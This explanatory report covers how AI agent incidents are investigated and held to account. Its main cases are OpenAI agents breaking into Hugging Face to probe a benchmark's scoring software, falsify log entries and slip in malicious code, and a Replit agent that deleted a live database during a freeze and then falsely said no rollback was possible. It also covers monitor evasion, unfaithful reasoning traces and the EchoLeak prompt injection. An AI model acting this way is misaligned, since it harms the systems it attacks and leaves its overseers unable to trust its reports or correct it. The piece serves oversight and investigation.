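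The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

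Most of the detail came from logs the agents had left on an outside machine, which Hugging Face recovered while stopping the attack. The company later used these logs to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and matched them with records from its own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary of that timeline. If the agents had deleted the outside logs, Hugging Face would have had to rely much more on its own servers' records.

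Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Those failures can help an investigator identify what an attacker wanted and which defences worked, but they also make the few successful actions harder to find. A company that logged only successful requests would have a shorter record but might miss the attempts that came before a break-in.

Hugging Face could determine much of what happened on its systems, but not who was responsible. OpenAI says the name of one of its internal servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

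The two sets of records also led to different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's scoring software worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model classified the agents, and the researchers didn't have time to check its results carefully. The results also depend on how far reasoning traces can be trusted, which the next section discusses.

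### What the outside investigators had

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and joined them as a contractor. OpenAI let the three examine its records at its offices.

| Resource | Amount | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Message-board entries | 1.2 million, forming over 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
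| Transcripts, with reasoning | About 1,300 | Most lacked some activity, and none had times for individual actions |
| Conversations with OpenAI researchers | Nine people | The researchers' own understanding was still changing |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits | OpenAI had originally planned two |
| Model credits | About $400,000 | OpenAI supplied them, for use with its own model |

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that much was missing, so they picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which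 the investigators already had.

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set, using a sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote each of 93 messages and a likely author for six more. From this and a separate estimate of lost activity, they concluded they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. A result of 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure from about 86 to 97 percent.

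The previous section recommended comparing two records in this way, and here it worked. Without the board, the investigators might have thought the first 285 transcripts were a nearly complete set. But the test can't reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the board, because both the search for transcripts and the completeness test started from the board.

OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time, spacing the actions in between evenly. To check this method, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls, and the estimates were accurate in most cases. The order of events across hundreds of agents therefore depends partly on estimates. A timestamp on each entry, the first field in the retailer's log,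 would have made this work unnecessary.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified entries, on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. A hash chain would not have exposed these false entries.

The investigators had far less access than METR had proposed in late July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. They therefore couldn't test whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

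### AI systems as readers of logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for each transcript and almost a century of full-time work for all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts, classified behaviour and picked out passages for people to read. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check properly.

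Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to doubt these readers.

- They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.
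- They may have lied. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were relying on a model that had itself cooperated in the misconduct. They saw no sign of lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed it.

Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI readers were "very credulous" (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). Greenblatt wrote that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI.

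The reliability of a finding depends on how the investigators reached it. They could check a quotation from a transcript against the original. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack depends on a model's classification of behaviour, so it could easily be off by a modest amount. Judgements about how cleverly the agents coordinated are less reliable still, because the investigators suspected that their AI readers exaggerated the agents' cleverness.

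Using a model from another developer, as Hugging Face did, avoids asking a model to judge copies of itself. It doesn't ensure that the AI reader is accurate, and Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include an error rate. An investigator could measure the error rate by planting known events in a few transcripts and counting how many the AI readers find. Any company that expects to do this work also needs to arrange access to a suitable model beforehand. OpenAI's filters obstructed METR's analysis too, until OpenAI switched them off for the investigators.

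### Scope and redaction

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The published report marks redactions and states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

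OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that the investigation "only covered a small part of the things that went on here". He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to AI companies' reasons for secrecy. She argued that outside experts already examine nuclear and aviation systems, even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

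METR's main defence is that a harsher arrangement might produce no investigation at all. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also note that OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts, answered questions openly and twice invited them back to fill gaps. METR took no payment apart from the model credits.

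The footnote is candid, but it confirms the critics' concern that an investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. The restricted scope seems a bigger problem than the redactions, because readers can at least see where most of the redactions are. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response process, so Wijk and colleagues can confirm much of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the run continue on 27 June and what they knew on 5 July.

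### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses models to check other models' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to get around safeguards. The claim is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach and discussed their plans at length. But OpenAI hasn't published the test behind the claim or the monitors' false-alarm rate, and it revised the system after learning what the agents had done. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if staff had again decided to let the run continue.

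OpenAI's new response rule addresses that risk more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June should have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed it as serious enough to page someone.

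If OpenAI meets both targets, it should triage an incident and begin to contain it in about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, because the agents first obtained internal data more than 11 hours before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It would have been far too slow for the retailer or PocketOS.

The August report lists all the measures below as "changes made", but some were still unfinished.

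| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitors for training, evaluation and internal coding | Running for frontier models; OpenAI was extending them to all work in which models use tools |
| Alerts to security and research staff | Connected to the monitors |
| Automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| A tool to stop evaluations across the company by type | In development |
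| Severity levels that determine the response | In development |

The severity levels matter as much as the 30-minute targets. With the hypothetical monitor above, pausing whenever staff were unsure could interrupt research many times a day. OpenAI would then be tempted to raise the threshold for paging staff until few alerts reached anyone.

OpenAI could reduce false alarms by watching some work more closely, such as attempts at tasks that no model had ever solved. ExploitGym had 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and they made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could also count related alerts together. If all 700 attacking runs had occurred in one day, the hypothetical monitor would have flagged about 630 of them, on top of its usual thousand or so alerts. Anyone comparing daily totals would notice a jump of that size, even if each alert looked minor.

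Outsiders have begun to check the monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that METR and Redwood had found gaps in the July version of the system. OpenAI said it had fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. The redaction terms were stricter than for the Hugging Face investigation because the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

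On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for longer assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether OpenAI could detect a model that was secretly working against its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

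These terms are better than August's in at least one respect, since they explicitly forbid redacting a finding just because it is embarrassing. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which employees Apollo interviews. Mother Jones and thezvi conclude that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

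## What records can say about why a model acted

Hugging Face and the outside investigators reached different conclusions about why OpenAI's agents attacked, and only the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. The retailer has a smaller version of this problem. Its log can show that the agent deleted the live customer table, but the retailer also wants to know why, and whether a different set-up would have prevented the deletion.

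| Question | In the retailer's case | What the retailer needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent deleted the live table at 14:32 | A complete and unaltered log |
| What caused it? | The model may have mistaken the table for a spare copy, or treated deletion as the last step of the job | The log to find possible causes, then tests to choose between them |
| What would have happened otherwise? | The agent might have spared a table with a clearer name | Repeated runs with the name changed |

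The retailer can answer some what-if questions without an experiment. For example, the database's code refuses deletions from accounts that lack permission, so the command would have failed if the agent's account had lacked it. No comparable rule determines what the model would have done if the table name had been clearer.

### Why an agent's log is hard to interpret

Suppose the retailer had used an ordinary script that compares email addresses and deletes the older of two matching records. An entry reading "deleted 1182, duplicate of 940" would have one meaning, because only one line of the script could produce it. An engineer could read that line and learn when the script deletes a record, including in situations that haven't happened yet.

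An agent's code doesn't show why the model generated `DROP TABLE customers`. The model may have been making room for a cleaned copy or freeing up storage, it may have confused two tables, or it may have followed an instruction someone hid in a customer's address field. The execution entry would be the same in all four cases. Other entries may rule out some explanations, but they often leave more than one.

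A fixed list of event types also covers only behaviour that somebody anticipated. If the agent writes a small program that reads, writes and deletes records, the log may record all of this as a "shell command", and a search for deletions would miss the deletions the program made.

Harmless entries can also add up to a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent reads 9,000 addresses, saves them to a file and uploads the file to a sharing service that the staff use every day. This could be a data leak or a backup that the manager requested. A rule that checks one entry at a time would allow every step, just as one of OpenAI's monitors could miss a model that split an access token in two. A rule that checks the whole sequence would also need information about the purpose of the upload to distinguish a leak from a backup.

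### The case for and against keeping reasoning traces

A reasoning trace may show why a model acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated. An investigator with only the tool calls couldn't have told whether the model had mistaken an automated message for consent.

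Outside testers depend on access to a model's reasoning. Apollo Research had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on one measure because it couldn't read the reasoning of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless leave reasoning traces out of the Flight Recorder. They argue that traces vary between developers and model versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a developer's contract may forbid customers from logging them.

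These are good reasons to keep traces out of a fixed list of fields, but not to discard them. The retailer could store each trace as a separate file, put its hash in the log entry, and set a shorter retention period and stricter access rules. A change in format would then do little damage. The contractual objection is harder to get around, because a retailer that receives only a summary can't keep the full text. The developer would have to keep it instead.

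### Do traces contain the real reason?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and as valid when the reasoning is correct. If a model deleted a live database table because it mistook the table for a spare copy, a trace containing that mistake would be faithful but not valid.

Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged influential hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39 percent.

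Young repeated the test on 12 openly released models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these answers whose trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

The percentages depend on who or what judges the traces. Three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, since a model can mention a hint without acknowledging its influence, but the gap suggests that a company loses a lot of evidence if it saves only final answers.

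For the retailer, a trace that mentions the misleading table name is useful evidence that the name influenced the deletion, but a trace that omits it is much weaker evidence that the name had no effect. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the name caused the deletion. If traces mention a real influence 60 percent of the time and never mention a false one, a trace without the name would lower that chance only to 29 percent. At the 25 percent rate from 2025, the chance would still be 43 percent.

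An investigator also can't validate a trace by checking the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models trained on artificial maths problems whose reasoning a program could check. Models trained with traces from unrelated problems still answered 82 percent of familiar kinds of problem correctly, without producing a single valid trace. The experiment didn't measure faithfulness, and the models may have done useful reasoning internally.

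*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier work in which traces seem most reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. This is a problem for the retailer, because comparing two tables may take a lot of written reasoning, but deciding to delete one of them can take very little.

### Less informative traces in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from the available evidence. In the system card's tests, a second model received Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer.

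Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning traces were less informative than its predecessor's at most trace lengths. Most of the overall difference arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty.

In two groups of tests, the difference remained even when the traces were equally long. The testers' change to the input affected Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. In one of these groups, which involved patients' opinions on health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did. Young, by contrast, found more acknowledgements in traces than in answers, so an investigator should keep both.

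OpenAI also reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, but violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A lower violation rate would make the traces less necessary for prevention, but it wouldn't help an investigator explain the violations that still occurred.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets a model repeat some of its internal calculations before writing the next word. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow models' reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design doesn't explain why Astra has more control over what its traces contain, and it is still investigating the cause.

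### What an agent says afterwards

When someone asks an agent after an incident why it acted, the model generates a new answer from whatever remains in the conversation. By then, the software may have shortened the conversation or removed the original reasoning. The explanation may therefore be inaccurate even if the original reasoning trace was faithful.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested such explanations by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted an instruction to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Some instructions gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. Each model answered 50 questions 100 times under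 each condition.

| Percentage of replies | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, no insertion | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Included the item, extreme reason inserted | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Included the item, plausible reason inserted | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Later disclosed the extreme reason | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Later disclosed the plausible reason | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

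The first three rows are strong evidence that text in a trace can change what a model does. The last two rows come from asking the models afterwards why they had left the item out. They usually gave another explanation, such as a wish to cover several fields of science.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe the follow-up as covering all 30,000 runs with an insertion, although DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item in 43.6 percent of its runs where the inserted reason was plausible. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4 percent, its rate among those runs would be 63 percent rather than 35. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to 7 percent. The reasoning was also planted, so the rates could differ for reasons a model generates itself.

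A case from July 2025 shows what can go wrong when someone relies on such an account. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part".

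| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had run commands without permission | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database |
| It had panicked when database queries returned nothing | A log could show the empty results, but not panic |
| Nobody could restore the database | Lemkin restored it |

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. He later wrote, in a post preserved by the AI Incident Database, that "the rollback did work". Rollbacks include database changes, according to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack. Checking that page or trying a rollback at once would have given Lemkin better evidence than the agent's answer.

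At least one news outlet, Analytics India Magazine, made the same mistake, reporting that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion". These "logs" appear to have been the agent's messages, which contained a guess about what the platform could do. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

An agent's account is best treated as testimony. It can help investigators decide where to look. Part of the Replit agent's confession was accurate, but its remorseful tone didn't make the rest more reliable. The restored database is much stronger evidence than anything the agent wrote about the database.

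### Replaying the run

Investigators can also rerun the same model on the recorded input. If the model deleted the table every time, they could change one detail of the input at a time until it stopped deleting it. In practice, though, the same input can produce different outputs.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the reply should be identical each time, but on most hosted services it isn't.

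Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in how busy the service is. A computer rounds decimal numbers as it adds them, so the order of the additions can affect the result:

- (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0
- 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A service processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers for each request, which can cause tiny rounding differences. If two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different word.

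*The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that Thinking Machines sent an identical request to a 235-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and received 80 different replies. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens. An agent's run could diverge further, because one different word may lead to a different tool call, and the log has no result for that call. The retailer would therefore need a test copy of its database, restored to its state before the run.

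Developers can make replies repeatable by using software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) puts the overhead at about 34 percent. Morph sells a code-editing model and promotes repeatable edits, so the figure is only a rough guide. Turning this software on after an incident may be too late to reproduce the original reply, because the original run would have used the ordinary calculations.

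The retailer can still learn a lot from inexact replays. Suppose the agent deletes the live table in 30 of 100 runs, but in only three of another 100 when the table has a clearer name. If the clearer name never causes a deletion that the old one would have prevented, the old name was necessary for about (30 − 3) / 30, or 90 percent, of the deletions. That is good evidence, though not proof, that the old name caused the deletion in the original incident.

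The calculation assumes that the test resembles the original task and that the model doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. The model version must also still be available. The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

### Checking which model produced an output

Replay can also help an auditor check whether a recorded reply came from the model named in the log. The auditor gives a trusted copy of the model the original input and the recorded reply, and the copy calculates how probable each recorded token was, given the text before it. This is usually faster than generating the reply again, because the chip can process all the tokens together.

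At temperature zero, nearly every recorded token should be the most probable choice for the auditor's copy of the model, except in a few near-ties. If 207 of a reply's 210 tokens match and the other three were near-ties, ordinary rounding could explain the differences. If 25 don't match and the copy gave many of them a very low probability, the reply may have come from another model, or the record of the input may be wrong. At higher temperatures, the auditor also needs the random seed, the starting number from which the software generated its random choices.

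The retailer couldn't run this check itself on a closed model because it wouldn't have a trusted copy, so the developer or an auditor with access would have to do it. Even a perfect match would only connect the reply to the model and the input. It wouldn't show when the model wrote the reply or whether the requested deletion took place.

### The information needed to find a cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to organise an investigation, based partly on how aviation and other industries study accidents. Investigators would look for a chain of causes of three kinds. System factors come from how developers train and build the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term "cognitive" doesn't assume that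 the agent has a human-like mind.

Applied to the retailer, the framework could produce hypotheses like these:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update made the model more likely to tidy up after a task | Exact model version; the developer's record of changes |
| Contextual | The table's name or the tool's description was misleading | The text sent to the model; the state of the database before the run |
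| Cognitive | The model overlooked a note marking the table as live | The complete input, including the note; the reasoning trace and actions |

All three could be true. An update might have made the model more likely to delete tables, and a misleading name might have led it to this one. The retailer could fix the name without waiting for the developer to find the fault in the update.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact model and system version, details of the tools, and settings such as temperature and random seed where these aren't sensitive. Developers and deployers should also keep complete inputs and outputs for every component, including guardrails, for an initial period, and longer if an investigation needs them. For severe incidents, investigators may need access to the model itself. A customer with a zero-retention agreement may have to accept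 that some causes will never be found.

Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw discovered by researchers that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data. From the public reports, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had recognised them and complied anyway. They argue that activity logs, reasoning traces and system documentation would allow a more precise diagnosis. That is plausible, but the case study doesn't test it. The experiments on faithfulness are also a reason to use replay to check any explanation found in a trace.

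### Verifying the procedure instead

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it. Disclosure can overwhelm readers with detail, and achieves little if they have no power to act on what they learn. Ananny and Crawford would have investigators look at the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, rather than assume the truth lies inside the algorithm.

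Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, also doubt that publishing a system's code is enough, but are more optimistic about technical checks. They propose that an organisation commit to its decision rule in advance by publishing a cryptographic value that fixes the rule without revealing it. It can later prove mathematically that it applied this rule to a particular case, while keeping the rule and other people's data secret. Outsiders don't need to fully understand the system to verify that the organisation followed its procedure.

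This suits the retailer's guardrails. The retailer could commit to a rule that no agent may delete a live table without a manager's signature, and later prove that its software applied the rule to every request. The proof would be useful even if nobody learned why the model generated a request to delete the table.

Checking that a procedure was followed works less well for the model's own choice. The procedure in that case is to run a particular model on a particular text, and the retailer might have followed it perfectly when the agent deleted the table. Ananny and Crawford's objection applies here, because neither the model's parameters nor a proof that the retailer used them would explain the decision. The retailer can protect itself with the rule on deletions, but the developer still has to look for the cause, since the same fault could affect customers who have no such rule.

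## Who may read the records, and who answers for what they show

The retailer can block deletions on its own, but even with a better log it couldn't make the model's developer look for the fault or reveal its findings. In 2007, the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an identifiable actor has to explain its conduct to a body entitled to question it, and may face consequences. A log supplies evidence for each part of this relationship but can't replace any of them.

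| Part | What the retailer's log offers | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An actor who answers | The agent's account and the manager who gave the instruction | A decision on who is responsible: the manager, the engineer who allowed deletions, or the developer |
| A body that may ask | Entries to ask about | The right to ask, from a contract, a law or a court |
| Consequences | The extent of the damage | A refund, a dismissal, a fine or a court order |

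The agent can't be the actor in the first row because it can't pay damages or lose a job, although the retailer can switch it off.

OpenAI's records were far more extensive than the retailer's but left a similar gap. They may show who advised letting the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, but the outside investigators' remit didn't cover that decision.

### Five ways to see a company's records

| Route | Current example | Can the outsider insist? | Who decides what the outsider sees? |
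|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | OpenAI's accounts of its agents' break-ins | Rarely, in the US | The company |
| Information on request | The EU AI Office's questions to developers | Yes | The regulator, if it knows what to ask for |
| Periodic audit | External auditors under the White House accord | No | The company and the auditor, by agreement |
| Evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic, four organisations at OpenAI | No | The company sets the limits, and the evaluators choose within them |
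| Continuous feed | None for AI; US share trading has one | Yes | The regulator, in advance |

Public reports reach the most readers, but they often come late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a disclosure framework and promised to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain".

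That promise goes further than US law. According to an explainer CNA carried the same day, companies have no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Other rules cover some incidents. A public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that investors would consider the incident important, and every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. An agent that escapes its sandbox but reads no personal information might trigger neither rule.

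### Regulators that can demand answers

The EU's AI Office used to depend on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. The Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Office can now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines.

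The Office sent its first binding requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

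On 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about their agents' escapes. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still didn't know how many there had been or which had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some from the press, she said, and the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The Office was still analysing the answers to its earlier questions.

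Virkkunen also said that the companies always have to report such incidents. On Küsters's narrower reading of the AI Act, the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased. The gap he identified will matter less in practice if developers accept Virkkunen's reading, but a court may have to decide if one refuses.

A regulator also has to know what to ask. The Commission has opened several channels that could help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*: a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a route for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report suspected violations by its developer. A European retailer could use the last of these to report a developer, but that wouldn't entitle it to see the developer's records.

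The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

California's dispute with OpenAI shows that a company served with a subpoena can still contest how much it must disclose. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the subpoena in September and sued the company on 16 November. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports OpenAI's reply that it has published a detailed technical report,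 commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations yet.

### Audits and the White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September has four layers of control: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an auditor who returns regularly, and an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports. Because the auditor returns regularly, they can choose which records to sample without waiting for a scandal. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the document creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

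The signatories have since agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of a December meeting.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

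The government's next step, a report on AI's risks and opportunities, is due at about the same time, by about 1 February. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to deliver it.

Audits are better at finding recurring weaknesses than single failures. If an auditor had picked 50 of 1,000 alerts at random, the chance of including the one from 27 June would have been 5 percent. But if staff had wrongly dismissed a tenth of all alerts, the sample would almost certainly have contained several examples.

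Legislators have also taken up audits. Illinois's SB 315 deals with periodic independent audits of developers. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. Even if the auditor looked at the same records, a statutory audit would have an advantage over the accord because a company couldn't drop it when the findings became inconvenient.

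### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers have often received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who has only the model can't examine those procedures.

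Anthropic has promised the most. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI gives its assessors narrower access, to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted by thezvi. Some of these assessors' assignments do more than others to help outsiders hold OpenAI to account.

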